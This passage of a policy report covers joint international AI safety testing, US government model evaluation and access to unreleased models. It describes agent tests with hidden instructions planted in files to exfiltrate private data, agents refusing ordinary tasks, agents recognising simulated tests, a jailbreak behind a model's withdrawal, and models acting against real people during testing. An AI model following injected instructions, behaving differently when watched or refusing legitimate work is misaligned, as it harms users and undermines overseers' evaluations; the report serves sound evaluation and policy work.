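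The automated judge worked as a first filter but missed mixed signals in the models' replies. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A judge that looks for clear refusals could mistake the first kind of reply for a refusal and the second for compliance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the short summary published in Paris, adds that the automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

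The second exercise also had a smaller part on cybersecurity, which Britain led. UK AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France had developed. It allowed ten attempts at each task. The summary's figure of over 130,000 cyber prompts comes from ten attempts at each of 13,000 French prompts, plus 800 Cybench runs. Japan and South Korea supplied translations so that the members could see whether the language changed the model's hacking ability.

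This time the members agreed on prompts before the cyber tests began and all used Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. This didn't require a formal standard, and they reported that it saved time compared with the November pilot, when they had to reconcile their set-ups afterwards.

### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. The members published it for their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest they had run. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the detailed results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

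**Fraud and leaks.** Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two agents, called Model A and Model B. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were ordinary requests with a trap. In one type, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, and the agent passed if it did not follow it. In another, the request was vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed. For example, a user might ask the agent to post some messages, one of which contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving the password out or asking what the user wanted.

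Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average and Model B about 23%. The best result for any language was 57%, compared with scores as high as 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but Seah and colleagues think they may indicate greater safety problems with agents.

An agent could fail a test without doing any harm, because the scoring also counted it as a failure if the agent refused an ordinary request or, in the vague or risky tasks, could not work the tools. Such failures were common. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of ordinary tasks. The low pass rates therefore reflect both unsafe actions and incompetence. A more capable agent could score better by using its tools correctly, or worse by finishing harmful tasks that a weaker agent fails to complete. Seah and colleagues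 recommend separate pass rates for each type of task, and extra measures that separate technical failures from unsafe ones.

Tools made translation harder. The institutes had to decide which parts of a program to translate, and sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the tool the task referred to. The tool then failed, which lowered the agent's score for a reason unrelated to safety. The tools were also simulations, and some did not behave like the real services they imitated. In English, Model A showed signs of recognising a simulation at least twice and Model B at least five times. One agent generated a false identity while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently, so these replies are weak evidence of what it would do for a real fraudster.

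Two other models judged the agents, and people checked the judgments. On average, one judge disagreed with the human label in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, while some judges marked it as a pass because it had not finished the task. Leniency is the more dangerous error in a security test because it makes a harmful agent look safe. The human labels have limits too, since annotators disagreed about, for example, whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

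**Cybersecurity.** Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on 79 tasks from an easier set called Intercode. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. All three testers began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

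| Setting | Change | Effect on success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Cybench or Intercode | Largest effect; Cybench was much harder |
| Temperature (randomness of replies) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Higher values hurt one model and not the other |
| Token limit | Doubled to 5 million | Almost none |
| Instructions to the agent | Extra prompts to reason | None that was significant |
| Tools | One tool removed | None that was significant |

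The sources disagree about which model was sensitive to temperature. UK AISI's summary names Model F, while Seah and colleagues name Model E in several places and explain that Model F had other settings that limited how varied its replies could be. The summary is probably mistaken. Either way, using a single temperature for every model would have put one of them at a disadvantage, so the institutes advise testers to try a few settings on a handful of tasks before the full test.

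The institutes found little benefit from token budgets above one million. To study smaller budgets without new runs, they took the finished runs and counted a success only if the model had used fewer tokens than a hypothetical limit. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but a larger budget did not help because the model kept repeating unproductive approaches. UK AISI warned that the finding might not hold for more capable models, and less than a year later Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. UK AISI's advice, which still applies, was to find the point where extra tokens stop helping and set the limit beyond it.

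The institutes also found faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores. Two institutes whose environments had different faults could report different abilities for the same model, and the final figures would not show why.

### Chance on "The Last Ones"

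Even with identical methods, results vary by chance. On 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The same was true of Model E on 39 tasks.

The effect is larger on a cyber range, where the whole test may be one long task. Suppose two institutes each run the same model ten times on The Last Ones, the first range that UK AISI saw a model complete. If the first institute records 3 successes and the second records 6, the model appears to have done twice as well in the second institute's test.

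A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is about 7%, the true rate at which 3 or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance of happening. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which 3 or fewer successes would have the same 2.5% chance. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

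| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 30% | About 7 to 65% |
| 6 successes in 10 runs | 60% | About 26 to 88% |

Any true success rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results. If the true rate were 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The institutes would therefore have no good reason to think that they disagreed or that one of them had elicited more from the model. They also couldn't conclude that their methods were equivalent, because ten runs are too few to rule out a real difference.

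This matters most near a threshold. If two governments had agreed to restrict any model that completed the range in at least half of its runs, the first would leave this model alone and the second would restrict it, though both would have followed the rule correctly. A threshold would need to specify the success rate, the number of runs, and what to do when the interval includes the cut-off.

More runs would help. Each institute would need about 42 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder Zero Energy range was $168 per run, so 42 runs would cost about $7,000. A government can afford that, but someone would still have to read the transcripts.

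Seah and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts from five to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty in their scores. This does not justify using only five runs on a range, because their scores were averages over 40 or 79 tasks, so good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancelled out. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the two institutes had used different prompts or token limits, as in the pilot, the difference between their scores could be even larger.

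### Where the United States took part

The American institute helped to lead the first exercise and had a much smaller visible role in the next two.

| Exercise | Led by | American role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader and tester |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Not named |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | Britain | Named for input and analysis |
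| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore | Not named |
| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Britain | Not named as a participant, but the testers used its code for Cybench |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also lists nine participants in the second exercise, and its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the same nine for the third. The United States is the only Network member missing from both. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* instead refers to ten countries, which may be the Network's full membership, since the reports themselves list nine participants.

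The lists give no reason for the American institute's absence, and little can be concluded from it. The institute contributed to the second exercise's cyber tests without appearing on the main list, and the United States stayed in the Network and hosted its next meeting. But the later exercises show that the other members could organise and run joint tests without American leadership, at least on models that did not require special access.

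### From joint tests to guidance

That meeting took place in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The members renamed the Network and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name was meant to reflect a focus on the science of measurement and on keeping up with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the change as part of a wider trend. Both descriptions fit, since the exercises had been about measurement from the start, and the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

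The Network's two leading members described its purpose differently. The British announcement emphasised public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the American institute took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The two members still agreed on technical points.

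UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. Several points of agreement reflect problems from the exercises. The members agreed that testers should state their purpose before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, estimate the uncertainty in their results, read transcripts for faults and consider different languages. They also agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

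The unresolved questions show more clearly how far the Network is from a recognised standard. The members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, so they still lacked a common reporting format. Nor had they agreed on how much a tester should disclose when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They also disagreed about whether a test should always start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Without one, it is difficult to say what score should cause concern.

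Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES. It covers only automatically scored tests, and some of its advice follows directly from the joint exercises. For example, testers should always score answers in the same way, but may need different prompts to find each model's best performance. They should also compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and record every prompt change and its effect on the result.

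The guidance leaves out much of what a security tester needs. It does not cover safeguard tests, human uplift studies (which measure whether a model makes people better at a task), or how to interpret results, and it refers readers to other sources for the special problems of testing agents. A tester could follow it when giving a model a multiple-choice biology exam, but it does not cover the main questions about a test like Zero Energy, such as how to build the range and equip the agent. The members presumably began with automated tests because they are easier to agree on, and new testers are likely to run them first.

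Three members also published short papers on the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised testers with limited resources to start with quick tests and to decide in advance which results would change what they do next. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI product rather than the model alone. UK AISI said further guidance would focus particularly on agents. It did not mention a fourth joint exercise, and the Network's published work in 2026 has been mainly guidance and discussion.

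### What the exercises did not test

The pilot, the language tests and both sets of cyber tests used open models, and only the fraud and leaks tests added one with closed weights. The institutes did not have to negotiate early access with a developer, protect an unreleased model from theft or finish before a launch date, so none of the three exercises rehearsed a pre-deployment test. They could also share code and transcripts freely, which is how they found the cause of their different maths scores. With an unreleased model, a developer might let each institute see the transcripts but forbid them to exchange copies, and a similar error could then go unnoticed.

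The joint tests also covered less dangerous subjects than security testing does. The members tested hacking ability on puzzles with a hidden answer, but not on a full simulated network. They did not test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Much of the work on languages and agents concerned fraud, privacy and intellectual property, where testers can exchange prompts across borders without much risk. Weapons questions would be harder to share, because both the questions and the correct answers could be dangerous.

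The members did not try to agree on a score that would make a model too dangerous to release. In its summary of the second exercise, the Network warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release. The exercises therefore give good evidence about why institutes get different scores, but almost none about whether their governments would act in the same way on a score they all accepted.

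## How the United States tests frontier models

The American government can test unreleased models, which the Network's exercises did not cover, because several of the companies that build them are American and have agreed to the testing. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers, and an executive order in June 2026 gave the security agencies their own process. Developers take part in both voluntarily.

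### CAISI's agreements

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the parties to the older partnerships had renegotiated them to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice.

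By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, but it gave no breakdown. An evaluation could be a quick benchmark or weeks of attempted attacks, so the total is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which capability evaluations require. Experts from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes, and they regularly give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters most for weapons because a tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer is correct. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, lists classified intelligence and expertise in chemical,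 biological and nuclear defence among the things no private company can replicate. It also urges the government to obtain classified computers for CAISI that can run frontier models, so CAISI may be limited in how much classified testing it can do in practice.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3, which covers testing, gave three departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers whose models score highly.

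A participating developer can first ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". That decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

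Under the text, the government can get a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public gets it. News reports usually describe this instead as a review of up to 30 days before release. If a developer planned to supply its partners on 1 March 2027 and the public on 22 March, the government could have the model from 30 January, about seven weeks before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would also be within the terms.

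An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days should be enough to run a test that already exists. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took less than two days, and a tester with enough computers can do several runs at once. But building a range like Zero Energy took UK AISI five months, so the American agencies need their tests ready before a model arrives.

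The order spreads the work across several agencies and does not mention CAISI.

| Agency or official | Role under Section 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Treasury, NSA, and the cyber defence agency CISA | Lead the design of the benchmarks and the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models count as covered |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology assistant | Advise on the design and on the NSA director's decision |
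| NIST | Advises on the design, but is not on the list of those the NSA director must consult |

This leaves the United States with two overlapping systems. CAISI is the industry's main contact, and its agreements cover national security risks in general. The order covers only cyber abilities and puts the NSA in charge of the threshold. Section 3 does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI is the usual counterpart for foreign institutes, but it does not set the cyber threshold that they might want to agree on with Washington.

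Section 3 also says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order did not define a covered model and relied on existing budgets. The service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

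An executive order is also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in Order 14409 resemble those in President Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order, which Trump rescinded on the day he took office in January 2025. Another government that aligned its testing with Order 14409 could not be sure that the next president would keep the order.

### The unpublished framework

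A White House official told The Next Web, a technology news site, that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline in early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the framework was voluntary and limited to hacking, and that talks on the next steps had begun. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details.

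Only unnamed sources have described the vetting's scope. They told Politico, according to Semafor, that it would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, it would not cover a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, though CAISI could still test such models separately, as it did in July.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Published test questions could end up in a model's training data, and a developer that knew the exact threshold might try to stay just below it. A Semafor columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start on cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private. He also thinks critics overestimate what the government is hiding, because the science of testing is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe.

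Critics reply that the government does not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods, and that secrecy gives the public no reason to trust the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert placed to catch a mistake. The joint exercises give this worry some support. In the Network's pilot, three competent teams got different maths scores from the same model because of faults in their software, which they found only by comparing code.

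The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for test questions than for the rest of the framework. UK AISI published its method for Zero Energy, and the White House could similarly say which kinds of model its framework covers, how many attempts it allows and who checks the scores, without revealing any test questions. Other governments need that information to adopt the American method or judge whether to accept its results.

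### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used an export control directive, rather than the order, to force Anthropic's model Fable 5 off the market. Export controls normally limit who abroad may receive American technology, but *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, describes how this directive in effect suspended access to Fable 5 everywhere. Anthropic's statement on the directive also named a second model, Mythos 5.

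According to Sexton, the directive came after another company found a jailbreak and told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton says it was not based on a systematic evaluation or on a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report whose headline attributes the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

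A jailbreak alone cannot have been enough reason for the withdrawal, at least not as a general rule. UK AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so if every jailbreak led to a withdrawal, no frontier model would stay on sale. The officials must have thought this case was worse in some way, perhaps because of what the jailbreak unlocked or how easily others could copy it, but they published no test of severity that a developer could apply to its next model.

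Sexton suspects unequal treatment, arguing that GPT-5.5 has similar capabilities but drew a very different response. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's relationship with the Defense Department broke down. The evidence for this is weak. His source for the similarity compares the two models as coding tools, which is little evidence of how dangerous each is once jailbroken, and officials may have had classified information that justified the difference. The episode also suits his memo's argument for a new law. But the government gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot rule out favouritism.

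The procedural problem is easier to establish. CAISI had agreements with developers and an executive order had just created a review process, yet the government seems to have used neither to reach its decision. Order 14409 could not have prevented this, because its promise not to require licences applies only to Section 3 and does not affect export law. A developer could therefore cooperate with every voluntary test and still suddenly lose its market. Customers in other countries also lost access because of a decision whose grounds the US government had not explained to its own public.

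### CAISI's condition in November 2026

CAISI was struggling by the autumn, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also acted as CAISI's director.

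Sexton gives the budget as $15 million, and neither source explains the difference. Either sum is small for the job. Computing is probably not the main expense, since a dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000. It is likely to cost more to employ specialists who build the ranges, read the transcripts and know enough about weapons to judge an answer. CAISI could hardly match UK AISI's technical staff on $10 million.

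CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It still helped write the October guidance on AI agents that act without instruction, which asks developers to report such incidents voluntarily to CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But guidance does not replace test results, because other institutes can compare their methods with CAISI's only if they can see what it found and how. Public reports were the simplest way to show them.

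Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, so the details remain uncertain. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a foreign government deciding whether to rely on CAISI's results would probably worry more about softened findings, since even a well-funded tester is of little use if political staff can alter its findings.

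CAISI's role is also in some doubt. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private evaluation firms, but the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that CAISI can use classified knowledge and does not depend on developers' fees. These advantages are of little use if CAISI lacks the staff to act on them, and OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

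### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration responded to the summer's AI incidents with a new agreement and a new body. In late September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it left open the possibility of later regulation. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among the six.

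The companies promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such an audit would differ from a capability evaluation, because a model can work exactly as intended and still be able to take over a company's network for a customer who asks it to. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but by early November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping to it.

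In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

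The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), this began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber risks, biosecurity and control over models. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the accord. A White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

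The part most relevant to testing is a system Michael is to build for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If it had existed in June, the company that jailbroke Fable 5 might have had an obvious place to send its finding, but officials would still have needed a rule for what to do next. The Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so the task force is unlikely to do much for model testing.

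### Proposals for repair

Most critics agree that CAISI needs more money or that someone outside the companies should check their models, but they disagree about whether the tester should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint and Sexton's memo would make testing compulsory, while the Federation of American Scientists would improve the existing order. A fourth proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), circulated in November without a named author and is modeled on nuclear and weapons oversight.

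| Proposal | Who would test | Compulsory? | Could the government stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | No |
| Sexton | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Yes | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres, with the agencies deciding | No | No |
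| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the companies | Yes | Not specified |

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and have its director report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI would test the most capable models before public release and recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. In the autumn, OpenAI repeated its support for public pre-deployment testing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

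This would give the public much more information, and a developer that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to defend the decision openly. But the blueprint also sets a deadline for CAISI, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed it. On its present budget, CAISI might miss the deadline often, and the requirement would then have little effect. To address this, OpenAI proposes that the requirement begin only when CAISI has enough staff and expertise. This is sensible, but Congress could then delay compulsory testing indefinitely by failing to fund CAISI. OpenAI would also benefit from the limits it proposes, since its own models would be among those tested.

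Sexton thinks a model that fails its review should stay off the market. He notes that the government can already block a model, as it did with Fable 5, so the choice is between a predictable procedure and an improvised one. If CAISI had the power to block models, it could easily use classified information, but a president could misuse that power to punish a company. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them, which might make them lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, such an auditor would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Under either arrangement, he wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, ten times its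 current budget as reported by the Associated Press.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal is the easiest to carry out because it keeps the order's voluntary framework and classified tests. The Defense Department would appoint government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards from outside the NSA. These centres have secure buildings and cyber experts, and take no money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or power company could see whether it might qualify. The centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. They might catch technical errors, but a foreign government would have only a little more reason to trust the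 outcome.

The anonymous framework proposes the closest oversight of companies. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to models and facilities, much as examiners do at large banks, and would check the safeguards while a model was still in development. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil penalties for hiding serious risks.

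Permanent examiners could find problems that a 30-day review would miss, including dangerous use of a model inside the company before any release. The hazard scale looks harder to deliver, since even the EU Code of Practice took longer than the six months allowed here. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because inspectors can classify a nuclear site largely by the material it holds, whereas a model's measured ability changes with the tester's prompts and token budget. A hazard level would therefore need an agreed test protocol, which the framework does not include.

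The proposals also differ over state law. OpenAI proposes that federal law override state rules on the same frontier risks, so that developers face one set of requirements. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits as a minimum, with states free to add more. A single American rule would be simpler for other countries to recognise, but it could be weaker than the strictest state laws it replaced.

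Compulsory testing would require an act of Congress, which Democrats won control of in the November elections. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that is probably achievable for an AI bill. However, Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass, and for narrower measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, though neither of those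 two measures would fund evaluations at CAISI.

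## Access to unreleased models and containment during tests

A foreign institute can test an unreleased model only if it is allowed access. It should also be able to prevent the model from being stolen or doing harm outside the test. UK AISI had trouble with both access and containment in 2026. In July, models it was testing acted against real people and organisations. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

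### Three forms of access

A tester may use a model's public interface, the website or software connection that customers use. The developer may instead provide a private interface with some or all of the safeguards removed, while keeping the model on its own servers. Or the developer may give the tester the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to run on the tester's own computers.

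| Form of access | What the tester can learn | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | Whether the released safeguards hold | The developer can read the tester's questions |
| Private interface without safeguards | What the model can do, before its release | A thief who gets the tester's login can use an unprotected model |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and what it can do after retraining | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |

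Testers who use the public interface get the same access as any other user, including criminals. This suits tests of safeguards but not evaluations of capabilities, and it is not available before deployment. It adds almost no danger to the public, although a government may not want a company to read its questions about nerve agents.

A private interface lets testers evaluate a model's capabilities before release, but their queries still pass through the developer's servers. The developer can record every request and cut off access at any time. Testers also have to rely on the developer to tell them which version of the model they are testing. UK AISI had a mild form of this problem with GPT-5.5, when a configuration fault prevented it from checking OpenAI's final safeguards.

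A tester who has a model's weights can study its internal activity, retrain it, and repeat a test years later without asking anyone. In October 2026, AISI published a study of data filtering, the practice of leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data as a safeguard. The filtering worked in open-weight protein models, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. A tester who could only send the model questions would have struggled to discover that. But a developer cannot cancel stolen weights as it can a stolen password, and a thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The tester also needs computers powerful enough to run the model.

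Open-weight models give every country this third form of access, but they lag behind the newest closed models. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with only open models could therefore study a dangerous ability in detail, but usually months after criminals could first try it on a released product.

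### The American request

In April 2024, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that August with the American institute, which planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the companies, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

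By September 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access to it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still received some of the most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

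On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Andy Burnham met Donald Trump in New York on the day of the launches, during a trip on which he promoted UK AISI as a leader in AI safety.

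The evidence for the request is good, but all of it comes from unnamed officials. A senior administration official explained the policy to Politico, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply. The British government's public statement avoided the question, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

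The companies' response is less clear. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, judging by Mythos 5.1, but the company has not said that it withheld the model for that reason. There was no public evidence in September that OpenAI had withheld anything.

The American official gave two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. That is reasonable, since a model that can break into networks is a threat to the government's own, and Britain would probably want the same head start if the developers were British. The second, "because they're American companies", is a claim of national priority and has little to do with safety. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to check, because although UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks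 earlier, American agencies may have seen it first.

If they had, the policy delayed Britain's access but did not deny it, and its effect depended on how long the American review took. The press reports mention no time limit. UK AISI would lose little by waiting a few days, but if the review lasted until the launch, the institute could not test the model before deployment.

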